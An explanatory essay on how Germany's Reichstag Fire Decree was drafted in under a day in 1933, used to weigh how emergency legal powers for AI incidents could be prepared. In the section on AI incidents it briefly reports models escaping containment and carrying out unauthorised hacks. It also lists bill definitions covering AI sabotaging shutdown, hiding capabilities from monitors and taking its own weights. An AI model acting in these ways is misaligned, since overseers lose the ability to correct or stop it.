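# Emergency laws written within hours: the Reichstag fire and the question of preparing legal powers for AI incidents

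## What it means to prepare emergency law in advance

Emergency law lets a government do things during a crisis that ordinary law forbids or allows only through a slower procedure. The government might detain people without charge, close a factory or rule temporarily by decree. Some countries write these rules years before they need them, while others write them after the crisis has begun, occasionally within hours. In 1933 the German government suspended seven basic rights by decree less than a day after the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin, caught fire.

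Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. Suppose hospitals across a country lose their records tonight, and engineers suspect an AI model that has copied itself onto rented servers. The government would need to know by tomorrow which law it could use to respond. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, recommend working through cases of this kind in advance, asking who would detect the escape if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need. Such powers might include access to the companies that rent out computing capacity and a compulsory shutdown. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government did not have the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's summary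 in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

### Four degrees of preparation

"Preparing" can mean anything from writing a telephone list to signing an order with the date left blank. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

A response plan is a written procedure that sets out who does what in an emergency, but it creates no new legal power. Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, describes the War Book, the plan with which Britain entered the Second World War. Every department had a manual with checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. The planners wrongly assumed that people who had never seen the book could operate it. Britain stopped maintaining a War Book in 2004, and in April 2026 the head of its armed forces confirmed that the government was writing a new one. For AI, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI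 Emergency Preparedness*, urged the US government to adopt plans for specific scenarios, rehearse them in regular drills, and fix "triggers" that would set each plan in motion. These triggers would not give officials any new legal powers.

An unenacted draft is a law or decree written and kept ready, with no force until a person or body with authority enacts it. German officials had one in November 1932, an emergency decree drafted for an army exercise called the "Planspiel Ott" (Ott war game) and never enacted. Raithel and Strenge (2000) note in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* that some historians have seen it as a forerunner of the decree of February 1933.

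A standing power is one the legislature has already enacted, but it can be used only once its trigger is met, meaning that certain facts exist or a named official finds that they do. Part II of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a standing power that allows ministers to make emergency regulations, which Parliament must renew every seven days and the courts can review. No government has used it, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mason cites one explanation from the legal scholar Clive Walker, that politicians dislike admitting a crisis may be beyond their control and dislike submitting to the Act's checks.

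The most complete form of preparation is a pre-approved order, in which the authority decides in advance both that someone may act and what will happen, so the order takes effect as soon as its trigger is met. Stock exchanges have similar rules that halt trading when an index falls by a set percentage. A legal version for AI might be an order, signed in calm times, that cuts off all outside access to a model once a named official certifies that a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has left the developer's servers. The closest existing equivalents are voluntary. Several AI developers have made "if-then commitments", under which a predefined threshold of dangerous capability triggers specific safety measures. These settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. But a company can rewrite its own commitments. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the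 version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

Drafting an emergency law in advance is different from approving it in advance. Drafting settles the wording, while approval is the consent of whoever has the authority to give it, and either can exist without the other. The 1932 draft had been written but not approved. In Britain in 1939, Parliament approved a power without approving the wording of the regulations to be made under it. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, passed on 24 August, ten days before the country entered the war, let the government make Defence Regulations without a further vote on a bill. By the end of the war the government had made 377 of them, on matters from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting.

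In the summer of 1919 the German justice ministry drafted a model emergency decree, which the cabinet and the president approved as a template. It was more than a draft, but it had no force anywhere until the president issued a decree based on it for a particular area, as he did more than a dozen times by 1921. He and his ministers had approved the wording in advance, but they still had to decide each time whether to use it.

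| Preparation | Are the words ready? | Has the competent authority consented? | Work left after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response plan | Yes, for procedures | Not to any new power | Find an existing law that permits each step |
| Unenacted draft | Yes | No | Get the text enacted |
| Standing power | For the power; often not for the order | Yes, to the power | Find that the trigger is met; write and issue the order |
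| Pre-approved order | Yes | Yes, to the order itself | Establish that the trigger is met |

Moving down the table, less remains to do on the day, and more depends on the quality of the trigger.

### Trigger, time limit and review

An emergency power either lifts a prohibition, so that police may search a home without the usual warrant, or moves a decision from a slow body to a fast one, so that a minister can settle in an afternoon what a parliament would debate for months. Either way, somebody gains an authority that ordinary law withheld on purpose, and the conditions attached to the power determine how far it reaches and how long it lasts. Three of these conditions matter most.

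The trigger sets when an emergency power begins by specifying which facts are required and who judges whether they exist. If a statute requires that an attack "has occurred", an official who acts on a false alarm has acted outside the law. If it requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that one has occurred, the same official may act while the facts are still uncertain, and the order can be lawful even if the belief proves mistaken. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds current AI proposals dangerously unclear about who may use a shutdown power, what it would switch off, and when its use would be justified.

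A time limit sets when an emergency power ends, so the government must assemble a majority to continue it instead of leaving opponents to assemble one to stop it. The limit may apply to a single order or to the law itself, and lawyers call the second kind a sunset clause. The seven-day limit in the Civil Contingencies Act is about as strict as such limits get.

Review means that someone other than the official using the power, usually a court or a parliament, can check whether the trigger was met and whether the measures fit the emergency, and can undo the measures if not. It mostly comes afterwards, because the power is meant to allow fast action. The conditions also depend on one another. If nobody can check the trigger, the official can use the power just by asserting that it was met, and a time limit does little if the official who benefits from the power can renew it alone.

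Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, the basis of the 1933 decree, had all three parts in some form. If "public security and order" were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could take the measures necessary to restore them, with armed force if need be. He could also suspend seven basic rights, in whole or in part: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. The trigger was broad, and the president decided whether it had been met. The only time limit was the word "temporarily", with no date attached. For review, the president had to inform the Reichstag, which could cancel his measures by a simple majority, and the chancellor or a responsible minister had to countersign every decree.

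The breadth was deliberate. According to Raithel and Strenge, most people involved had come to see the older state of siege, which Germany had lived under throughout the First World War, as too rigid, and the drafters of the constitution wanted something flexible. They expected a later statute to supply the details, but the Reichstag never passed one, in part because Paul von Hindenburg, president from 1925, resisted any limit on his emergency authority.

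The Reichstag could cancel decrees issued under Article 48, but another article weakened this check by letting the president dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the deputies cancelled a budget decree by 236 votes to 221, and Hindenburg dissolved the house the same day. Government by decree then became routine. In 1930 the Reichstag passed 98 laws and the president issued 5 decrees under Article 48. In 1932 the Reichstag sat on 13 days and passed 5 laws, while the president issued 60 decrees.

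### Germany in February 1933

On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of a coalition between the Nazi party and the conservative German National People's Party. The historian Udo Grashoff describes the appointment as the result of a tactical manoeuvre by conservative politicians. The Nazis had been the largest party at the November 1932 election, with 33 per cent, but the coalition had no majority in the Reichstag, and a new election was due on 5 March. The Reichstag burned on the night of 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed a Decree for the Protection of People and State, now usually called the Reichstag Fire Decree, which relied on Article 48 and suspended all seven rights "until further notice". According to German History in Documents and Images' *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutz von Volk und Staat* (1933), police arrested thousands of Communists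 and Social Democrats while the Nazi election campaign went on undisturbed. The rights remained suspended until the regime fell in 1945.

### What counts as an AI incident

In a broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to serious harm, or acts outside the control of its developer or operator. An event of the latter kind is a loss-of-control incident, and it need not have a victim. Lawmakers have drawn the line in different places. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill to give the Homeland Security Department shutdown powers, lists four kinds of "covered incident", all of them outside structured testing:

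- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

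In the American text, only the entry on deaths and damage requires that anyone has suffered harm. The British proposal, Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, starts from danger to the public instead. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of important network and information systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The amendment also covers people who use an AI system to carry out an attack, even if the system stays under human control throughout. A model that hid its abilities from its monitors but did nothing else could therefore meet the American definition of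 an incident and not the British one.

The laws on AI incidents already in force mostly concern reporting. Mengesha and colleagues cite the serious-incident article of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, and California's SB-53, in force since January. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Each requires companies to tell the authorities what happened, but what the authorities may then do is a separate matter.

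Lawmakers proposed AI shutdown powers in 2026 although no AI incident had caused mass harm by December. The incidents they had seen were containment failures, in which systems escaped the limits their developers had set. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Two weeks later Lieu cited continuing unauthorised hacks of other companies by AI models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Parliament had published Sobel's amendment by 3 June, before the OpenAI disclosure.

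None of these texts is law. The British government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" in September, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The U.S. Congress recorded the American bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, but its text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, so the sponsors may already have had a draft when OpenAI made its disclosure.

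## How the Reichstag Fire Decree was written in a day

Historians have long argued over whether the Reichstag Fire Decree, too, existed before the event that prompted it, but they agree that it was issued within a day of the fire. The fire broke out shortly after 21:00 on 27 February 1933. By about 19:45 the next evening, Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister of the national government, was going through the finished decree with the envoys of the German states. In less than 23 hours, somebody had proposed a decree, officials had written it, the cabinet had discussed it twice, and the president had signed it.

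### The night of the fire

Hermann Göring was the first Nazi leader on the scene. He sat in Hitler's cabinet and ran the interior ministry of Prussia, the largest state, so he commanded the Berlin police. Mommsen's *Der Reichstagsbrand und seine politischen Folgen* (1964) reconstructs the night from court testimony, diaries and later statements. In his account, Göring arrived at about 21:30, just after the main chamber had burst into flames, and worried first about the tapestries and the library. The police caught one man inside the building, a 24-year-old Dutchman named Marinus van der Lubbe. Ludwig Grauert, head of the police section in Göring's ministry, made enquiries and heard that two Communist members of the Reichstag were under suspicion. Soon after 22:00, Göring put the whole police force on alert and ordered guards for public buildings.

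Hitler arrived at about 22:20 with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi party's head of propaganda, and Göring told him the Communists had set the fire. Sefton Delmer, a British reporter who had entered with them, heard Hitler say, "God grant that this is the work of the Communists." Delmer took this to mean that Hitler was not yet sure.

The Nazi leaders then met in the office of the Reichstag's president for about half an hour, until roughly 23:00. Rudolf Diels, head of the Prussian political police, tried to persuade Hitler that van der Lubbe had acted alone. By Diels's account, Hitler was beside himself and wanted the police to shoot Communist officials wherever they found them and hang the Communist deputies that night. Göring then gave so many orders, so chaotically, that Diels scribbled them on a loose sheet and later worried that he had missed some. The order sent by police radio was to arrest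 all Communist deputies and officials and ban all Communist newspapers. Göring had also wanted Social Democrats arrested, but Diels and his assistant apparently left them out.

Diels became the first head of the Gestapo and published his memoir in 1950, so he had reasons to present himself as the calm professional. Mommsen believes him here because the assistant, who had been on bad terms with Diels since 1934, wrote a separate account that matches his.

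The police needed no new law to make the arrests. In the first hours of 28 February they duplicated warrants citing § 22 of an emergency decree of 4 February, which already gave them a limited power to hold people in custody. Officials under the earlier democratic government had listed Communists to detain if it banned the party, and Göring had ordered his staff to update the lists. The police used the lists as a response plan and § 22 as a standing power before anyone had drafted the new decree. The official figure was 4,000 arrests over the following weeks, though many prominent Communists got away.

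Earlier in February, according to Grashoff's *Reichstagsbrand*, Göring had also made the SA, the SS and other right-wing groups into auxiliary police for use in "unrest", and had promised to protect officers who fired their weapons on duty. These auxiliaries were still organising when the Reichstag burned. Mommsen found that they played no significant part in the arrests in Berlin, which regular officers of the old political police carried out.

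At about 23:15 Hitler and Göring went on to the Prussian interior ministry, where Franz von Papen, the conservative vice-chancellor, joined them. Papen had been dining with Hindenburg when news of the fire came. He had hurried to the Reichstag, then gone back to inform the president instead of attending the meeting in the burning building. At the ministry Grauert suggested an "emergency decree against arson and terrorist acts".

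This is the first trace of the later decree. Grauert himself reported it in a conversation that Fritz Tobias, a civil servant researching the fire, recorded in October 1957. Grauert added that he had taken no part in the drafting. Raithel and Strenge infer that he wanted a legal basis for the arrests already under way. Nobody knows what he meant the decree to contain.

### The draft and the two cabinet meetings

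Overnight the task passed to Frick's ministry, which by Weimar custom took the lead on decrees under Article 48. The cabinet met from about 11:00 to 13:30 on 28 February, roughly twelve hours after Grauert's suggestion, with the decree as the last item on the agenda. Hitler opened by calling for a ruthless reckoning with the Communists that must not depend on legal considerations. He said that after the fire he no longer doubted the government would win 51 per cent at the election. Göring reported on the fire and on plans for terror attacks that the police had supposedly found in a search of the Communist party's headquarters on 23 February. Three decades later Mommsen could not establish what that material was.

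Frick's draft has not survived, but judging by the minutes, it was already close to the final text. The ministers argued about one clause, § 2, which let the national interior minister take over the powers of a state's highest authority if that state failed to take the measures needed to restore order. Germany was a federation whose states controlled the police, and the Nazis did not control the governments of several states, Bavaria above all. Papen objected that the southern states would resist. Hitler answered that the clause was only a precaution in case a state government refused to do what was necessary. Johannes Popitz, who was running the Prussian finance ministry, got the word *insoweit* ("to that extent") added, which limited the takeover slightly.

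Franz Gürtner, the justice minister, asked for the decree to also cover conspiracy, the use of poison as a means of terror, and preparation for murder. Raithel and Strenge take this as a sign that he had no part in the draft. The final text contains his additions in more precise legal language.

Around noon the Bavarian legation in Berlin told its government about the coming decree. Heinrich Held, the Bavarian premier, telegraphed Hindenburg that nothing in Bavaria called for a state of emergency. The cabinet met again at 16:15 for about three hours. Papen, who may have known of the telegram by then, proposed that the president, not the interior minister, decide when Berlin could take over a state's powers. He warned that Bavaria might otherwise proclaim its crown prince king. Werner von Blomberg, the defence minister, disagreed. Papen dropped the proposal and suggested changing "Reich interior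 minister" to "Reich government", and Frick agreed.

Papen seems to have hoped that the new wording would give him some say in how the government used § 2. But a senior official in Frick's ministry published a commentary the same year explaining that "Reich government" here meant the interior minister.

Only the cabinet reviewed the text, and it changed § 2 and the list of crimes. The minutes record no objection to § 1, which suspended the seven basic rights. Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the conservative party in the coalition, attended both meetings but, as far as the minutes show, said nothing about the decree. Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, so no parliament was sitting that could have cancelled the decree the day after it was issued.

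Hindenburg signed soon after the second meeting. The decree appeared in the official gazette, the Reichsgesetzblatt, and on the radio, and took effect the same day. Hindenburg left no record of his reasons. Otto Meissner, his state secretary, later defended the signature by pointing to similar decrees by Friedrich Ebert, the republic's first president. At 20:35 Held's office took down a telegram in which Hindenburg assured him that he intended only a special decree against Communist activities, not a state of emergency for the whole country, but the decree he had signed applied in every German state.

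### Where the words came from

Frick told the cabinet that he had first meant to extend the decree of 4 February, and had then modelled his text on a decree of 20 July 1932.

The decree of 4 February was largely an old draft. After Berlin's transport workers went on strike in November 1932, Papen's government, then in its last weeks, drew up an emergency decree that combined provisions from many earlier ones. It never issued the decree, which became known as the *Schubkastenverordnung*, the "drawer decree". Hitler's cabinet used the text within a week of coming to office. Section 2 of the February decree, the *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutze des Deutschen Volkes* (Reichsgesetzblatt, 1933), let the police break up a public political meeting if speakers called for disobedience to the law, or insulted or maliciously disparaged state institutions and senior officials.

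The decree filled six pages of the gazette. It was harsh and badly hampered the parties campaigning against the Nazis, but it defined the conduct it covered. It also kept the forms of judicial review and complaint to a higher authority, though Mommsen adds that the right of complaint achieved nothing in practice.

The decree of July 1932 was much shorter. On 20 July Papen, then chancellor, removed the elected government of Prussia. To guard against resistance, Hindenburg put Berlin and the surrounding province under military emergency rule for just under a week. The decree suspended all seven rights in one clause instead of listing what the authorities could restrict. The formula went back to the model decree of 1919, and Frick's officials used it for § 1.

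Mommsen suspects that they were in a hurry and found the February decree too unwieldy to amend. Instead they wrote a text that fits on a single page of the gazette. Extending the February decree would presumably have given the police some further listed powers, whereas the July model removed the protections altogether.

Frick may not have been candid with his colleagues. Raithel and Strenge point out that he had a motive to name the July decree, since Papen's government had issued it and Papen was present. But Blomberg's remarks to senior commanders on 1 March lend his account some support. According to one general's notes, Blomberg told them that Hitler's "clarity of purpose" had extended the decree to the whole country, and that the first plan had included military support. A regional decree carried out by the army would have resembled the one of July 1932 even more closely than the final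 version.

On the afternoon before the fire, the cabinet had approved another borrowed text, a decree against treason that copied almost word for word a draft Wilhelm Groener had drawn up as defence minister in March 1931. Hindenburg signed it on 28 February, the same day as the Reichstag Fire Decree. In its first month in office, Hitler's government put into force two texts that earlier governments had drafted and a third that its officials assembled largely from older parts.

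It is not known which officials assembled the decree. The interior ministry's constitutional section employed several men who had dealt with Article 48 since the early 1920s. Werner Hoche is a likely candidate. Mommsen names him as the author of the 4 February decree, and in mid-March Hoche published the ministry's semi-official commentary on the new one in a lawyers' journal. Raithel and Strenge think the text very likely drew on expertise from the early 1920s. An official who has written several emergency decrees can write another overnight without a prepared draft.

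The familiar wording may also have helped the decree through. Raithel and Strenge suggest that the cabinet and the president accepted it so smoothly partly because it continued a series of decrees they already knew. Papen and Popitz hesitated over the clause with the most new material, but ministers had seen the clause that did most to end civil liberty in Germany in earlier decrees.

### Was the decree ready before the fire?

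After the war, the speed with which the decree was written looked suspicious. Walther Hofer, a Swiss historian, argued in a collection of documents on National Socialism that someone must have prepared it well in advance, and that it was largely finished on the evening of the fire. The book was widely read. Vollnhals (2008) describes it as a readable paperback that cost 3.30 marks and had no competitor at that price, sold when a wave of antisemitic vandalism and the trial of Adolf Eichmann were making Germans less willing to look away from the Nazi past. A decree drafted beforehand would have been strong circumstantial evidence for anyone who suspected the Nazis of burning the building themselves.

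Mommsen, by contrast, was certain that nobody had planned such a decree before the fire. He describes the leaders as surprised, excited and half carried away by their own talk of a Communist rising. He noted that Frick's officials wrote a new decree when they could have amended the treason decree, which already covered some of the same matters, and he took this as a sign of improvisation. He also thought Hitler attached little importance to the decree and knew the draft only superficially.

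Raithel and Strenge side with Mommsen on the main point, since no known source shows any work on the decree before the fire. They also observe that Hofer got the timetable wrong. He believed the decree was out by the morning of 28 February, which would have left only the night to write it, but it came out that evening.

They disagree with Mommsen about how improvised the text was. They think he exaggerated the panic and paid too little attention to the older decrees that the drafters could draw on. Blomberg's remark about Hitler's clarity of purpose is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the chancellor had barely looked at the text. Mommsen left open who had thought of suspending the basic rights outright instead of merely restricting them, but the idea had been in the ministry's files since 1919. Hans Rothfels, who introduced Mommsen's article, accepted that the decree was improvised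 but wondered whether Mommsen underrated how purposefully Hitler had acted.

The lack of evidence for an earlier draft would mean more if the files were fuller. The only official papers that survive on the making of the decree are the minutes of the two cabinet meetings, and those of the afternoon meeting are extremely brief. The interior ministry's files on Article 48 contain nothing about it. The memoirs do not fill the gap. Papen, who was present, evidently confused the decree with the treason decree of the same day. Someone might have sketched the decree in January without leaving any trace in the surviving records.

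The indirect evidence is better, and it suggests that the drafters had no finished text beforehand, though it does not rule out a rough outline. Frick described changing his mind about which decree to build on, and the justice minister arrived with additions the drafters had not thought of. The first plan seems to have been regional. That night, the police relied on § 22 of an older decree.

Some later writers proposed the "Planspiel Ott" war-game draft as the decree's source, and in 1999 three of them treated the resemblance as a hint that the Nazis had started the fire. Raithel and Strenge reject the draft as the source, mainly because its list of penalties differs from the decree's. The Reichstag Fire Decree is much closer to the decrees that presidents had issued in 1923 and July 1932.

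Whether a draft existed is a separate question from who burned the building. A government can keep a decree ready for an emergency it does not cause, as Papen's had done with the transport strike. Arsonists inside the government would not have needed a draft, because they could count on the interior ministry to write one within hours.

### Who set the fire

The authorities expected a Communist attack even before the fire. On 27 February, the day of the fire, the criminal police office in Berlin warned by radio that the Communists were planning armed attacks on police patrols around election day, and suggested detaining party officials. Mommsen doubts that the warning was accurate but thinks the police believed it. Under questioning afterwards, van der Lubbe called his act a signal and said it was time to strike at a system hostile to the workers. The officials listening, including Berlin's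 police president, took this to mean that an uprising had begun.

Martin Sommerfeldt, Göring's press chief, wrote a sober account of the fire that night. Göring called it rubbish and complained that it read like a police report. The Prussian press service instead told the country that the fire was a beacon for "bloody uprising" and civil war. Mommsen observes that even if Göring had come to believe in a lone arsonist, he could no longer say so without making himself and the police operation look ridiculous, because the arrests had already committed him to another explanation.

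Parts of that explanation soon proved wrong. Detectives had thought that van der Lubbe was implicating the Social Democrats too, and on 22 March the investigating judge had to deny this in the press. Göring had announced that van der Lubbe was carrying a Communist party card, but the officers who arrested him had found none. Asked about this in court in November, Göring replied that "as it could not be tested immediately it was announced as a fact". Diels, who was better placed to know than almost anyone, thought on the night of the fire that van der Lubbe had acted alone, then suspected Communists behind him, and within three weeks was considering whether Nazis had been involved.

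The government wanted van der Lubbe executed, but when he lit the fire, the heaviest penalty for arson was life imprisonment. The Reichstag Fire Decree raised it to death the next day. A legal opinion for the justice ministry on 4 March concluded that only the old penalty applied to him. On 7 March the cabinet discussed changing the law retroactively. According to the minutes, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Kabinettsbesprechung über eine Gesetzesänderung nach dem Reichstagsbrand* (1933), Popitz feared that the Supreme Court would not accept such a decree, and Hitler offered to sound out the court's president. Hindenburg refused to sign a retroactive decree. At the end of March the Enabling Act gave the cabinet power to make laws without him, and on 29 March the cabinet extended the Reichstag Fire Decree's death penalties to acts committed since 31 January.

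The trial opened on 21 September at the Supreme Court in Leipzig. Van der Lubbe's co-defendants were Ernst Torgler, leader of the Communists in the Reichstag, who had turned himself in the day after the fire, and three Bulgarian Communists, Georgi Dimitrov, Blagoy Popov and Vasil Tanev. On 23 December the judges acquitted all four co-defendants for lack of evidence and sentenced van der Lubbe to death, but maintained that a Communist conspiracy had been behind the fire. Van der Lubbe was guillotined on 10 January 1934.

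The verdict came 298 days after the decree. The acquittals had no effect on the decree because none of its clauses depended on who had burned the Reichstag. Article 48 let the president judge whether there was an emergency, and the preamble gave the decree's purpose as defence against Communist acts of violence in general.

Few outside Germany believed the Leipzig court's theory of a Communist plot. The Communist publicist Willi Münzenberg ran a campaign from abroad, partly with forged documents, that blamed the Nazis, and for years after the war most historians also blamed them. From 1959 Tobias argued, first in the magazine *Der Spiegel* and then in a book, that van der Lubbe had told the truth and acted alone.

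Mommsen went over the evidence and agreed. The detectives who first questioned van der Lubbe had believed him. Göring and Goebbels had been genuinely surprised, and Goebbels had taken the first telephone call for a bad joke. Even the prosecution had conceded that one man could have covered the route through the building. At a reconstruction, van der Lubbe said he would have gone about it differently had he known the layout, because he had used up his firelighters before he reached the main chamber. This sounds true, but sceptics have asked ever since how a man with no firelighters left set a large hall ablaze within minutes.

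Mommsen's conduct damaged the case he was making. In 1962, according to the historian Moll, Mommsen, who then worked for the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich, did everything he could on its behalf to stop the publication of a manuscript critical of Tobias, and succeeded. Among other things, he suggested pressuring the author's employer and bluffing with legal threats. The institute's leadership has since called these methods completely unacceptable by scholarly standards. The suppression does not make Tobias wrong, but it means that for years the lone-arsonist account faced less criticism in print than it should have.

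The American historian Benjamin Carter Hett reopened the question in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014), arguing that van der Lubbe could not have set the fire alone and that men of the SA were probably involved. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the detectives. Mommsen thought that the officer who led the first interrogation had no reason to excuse himself after the war. Hett argued that men who went on to serve the Nazi police had a strong motive to present their work in 1933 as honest.

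In 2019 German newspapers published an affidavit that a former SA man, Hans-Martin Lennings, had sworn in 1955. Lennings stated that he and others had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag and had noticed smoke and a smell of burning when they arrived. He said that when they protested at van der Lubbe's arrest, the police held them for a week and made them sign a paper saying they knew nothing. If this is true, van der Lubbe could not have started the fire. But Lennings swore to it 22 years after the event, when rumour had had a long time to affect his memory, a problem Mommsen saw in nearly all the surviving witnesses. Most historians still hold that van der Lubbe acted alone. In January 2008 German prosecutors set aside his conviction under a law that annuls unjust Nazi judgments, without deciding who had set the fire.

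## What the decree kept and dropped from earlier emergency decrees

The Reichstag Fire Decree has six short sections, and most of its wording was older than Hitler's government. Section 1 suspended the seven basic rights. Sections 2 and 3 allowed the national government to take over the powers of a state and required state and local authorities to obey it. Sections 4 and 5 set punishments, including death. Raithel and Strenge, who compared the decree clause by clause with its predecessors, point out that emergency decrees had been short and general since 1919. Some historians have instead blamed its brevity and loose wording on the hurry of 28 February.

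The justice ministry took most of that year's model decree from the Prussian state of siege, under which military commanders had governed during the First World War, and added property and the secrecy of the post to the rights a government could suspend. Friedrich Ebert, president until 1925, issued decrees that used parts of the model in different combinations. In September 1923, after Bavaria had declared its own emergency, he issued the first such decree to cover the whole country. Papen's government used the model for Berlin in July 1932, and Frick's officials used it again in February 1933.

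| | Model decree, 1919 | September 1923 | Berlin, July 1932 | February 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Restore public security and order | Same | Same | Defence against Communist acts of violence |
| Area | One named district | Whole country | Berlin and Brandenburg | Whole country |
| Seven rights suspended "until further notice" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who takes over | Defence minister, who may delegate to commanders | Same | Same | National government, where a state fails to act |
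| Civilian official must approve restrictions on rights | Yes | Only where the government appoints one | No | No |
| 1916 safeguards for detainees | Yes | No, then added after three months | No | No |
| Special courts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heavier penalties only for acts after publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clause missing |

### The suspension of rights

Historians quote § 1 more than any other part of the decree, but it is the least original part. It suspends seven articles of the constitution and allows the authorities to restrict liberty, speech, the press, assembly and association, to intercept letters and calls, to search homes and to seize property "also beyond the legal limits otherwise prescribed", in the English text of German History in Documents and Images' *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*. The model decree had the same clause, with only the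 article numbers different, because the justice ministry wrote it while the constitution was still a draft.

The decree kept the phrase "until further notice" from the model decree. Most of the decrees that followed the model also used it, and only a few, in 1920, used "temporarily" instead. The phrase has misled some readers. The historian Hans-Ulrich Thamer contrasted it with the word "temporarily" in Article 48, as if the Nazis had slipped it in.

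The word "temporarily" also meant little in practice. According to the index of Reichstag records at the Bavarian State Library, a decree of March 1931 repealed emergency measures that included an August 1923 order on the surrender of foreign assets. That order had stayed on the books for more than seven years, through the republic's calmest period.

### The safeguards for prisoners

The model decree counterbalanced its first clause with § 5, which allowed people to complain to the defence minister about a commander's orders and applied a law of 4 December 1916 to anyone who lost their liberty. The Reichstag had passed that law during the war, after many complaints about the army's use of *Schutzhaft* ("protective custody"), which meant detention without a criminal charge.

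The 1916 law allowed such detention only to avert a danger to the security of the country. Its text, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Schutzhaft*, sets out what had to happen next:

- The authorities had to issue a written warrant stating the facts behind the arrest, and show it to the prisoner.
- A judge had to hear the prisoner's objections by the day after the arrest.
- The prisoner could consult a lawyer at any time, and after two weeks could demand that a judge appoint one. The lawyer could see the file.
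- The prisoner could appeal at any time to the Reich Military Court, where four judges and three officers decided the case.
- The warrant lapsed after three months. To hold someone longer, the authorities had to examine the facts again and issue a new warrant, and the court had to rule even if the prisoner had not appealed.
- If the court found that the grounds for detention had been missing, it had to award compensation.

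Ebert's decrees of 1919 to 1921 kept this protection but adjusted it. A decree of April 1920 replaced the military court with a committee of seven, at least four of whom had to be qualified as judges. It also let newspapers appeal against a ban to another committee, chosen by the states' chamber. In October 1919 the interior minister promised parliament a new detention law, but it never came.

The most important emergency decree of Ebert's presidency, issued in September 1923, was the first to omit the protection. The government restored it only on 23 December, when the worst of the crisis was over, after many complaints about detentions and a motion by the Social Democrats in the Reichstag. It added two paragraphs to the decree. One allowed newspapers to contest a ban, and the other applied the 1916 law, with complaints going to the constitutional court at Leipzig. Nobody has established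 how many people the authorities held between September and December. A narrower decree of February 1924 included the protection, but the Berlin decree of July 1932 and the war-game draft of that November omitted it.

Many books nevertheless state that the omission was new in 1933. The claim goes back to Arnold Brecht, who had worked on emergency decrees as a senior official in the interior ministry from 1921 to 1927. In an account of the republic's end that he published from exile in 1944, he called the omission "a terrible gap" and wrote that Ebert's decrees had always contained the safeguard. Raithel and Strenge suspect that he was partly defending the practice of the years in which he had served. In his memoirs of 1966 he admitted the gap of 1923 in a footnote but still left out July 1932. The historian Ulrich Kolbe had corrected him in 1965, but well-known books by Joachim Fest and Gordon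 Craig repeated the claim in the following years.

If Frick told the cabinet the truth about his model, the text his officials copied on the night of the fire already lacked the protections, so they did not have to strike any out. They could have put them back, but no surviving source shows whether anyone suggested this.

Earlier decrees had already removed another check in stages. Under the model decree, a military commander could restrict basic rights only with the consent of a civilian commissioner. In 1923 this consent was required only where the government had appointed a commissioner, and the Berlin decree of 1932 did not provide for one.

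### A named enemy and a power over the states

The two largest changes in February 1933 were the added promise of "protection of people and state" and the added aim of defence against Communist violence. Earlier decrees of this type had been issued to restore "public security and order", the wording of Article 48, but the new one dropped that phrase from its title and opening. A decree of May 1932 against the Communist "godless" movement was a small precedent, but no earlier general suspension of rights had been aimed at one party.

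The decree named the Communists as its target, which on paper narrowed its scope. Several newspapers stressed this limit, perhaps hoping to hold the government to it. On 3 March the liberal *Vossische Zeitung* reasoned that the decree would not cover measures with other political purposes. An instruction from Göring's ministry, dated the same day, extended it to everyone who worked with the Communists or supported their aims, even indirectly.

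The other addition was § 2, which let the Reich government take over a state's powers if it decided that the state had not done enough to restore order. The model decree and its military successors gave executive power to the defence minister. In 1920 and 1921 Ebert had also used a civilian version, in which the interior minister appointed commissioners for particular regions. The 1933 decree was the first to impose a civilian emergency on the whole country, and it appointed no commissioners.

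This arrangement suited the balance of power in early 1933. Blomberg wanted to keep the army out of domestic fighting, and the Nazi leaders probably doubted its loyalty. They also did not need the army. Nine years earlier, its head had called a civilian emergency a blunt weapon because the states controlled the police. Since then, Papen had taken over Prussia and its police, Nazis had come to dominate six smaller state governments, and Göring had made the SA auxiliary police.

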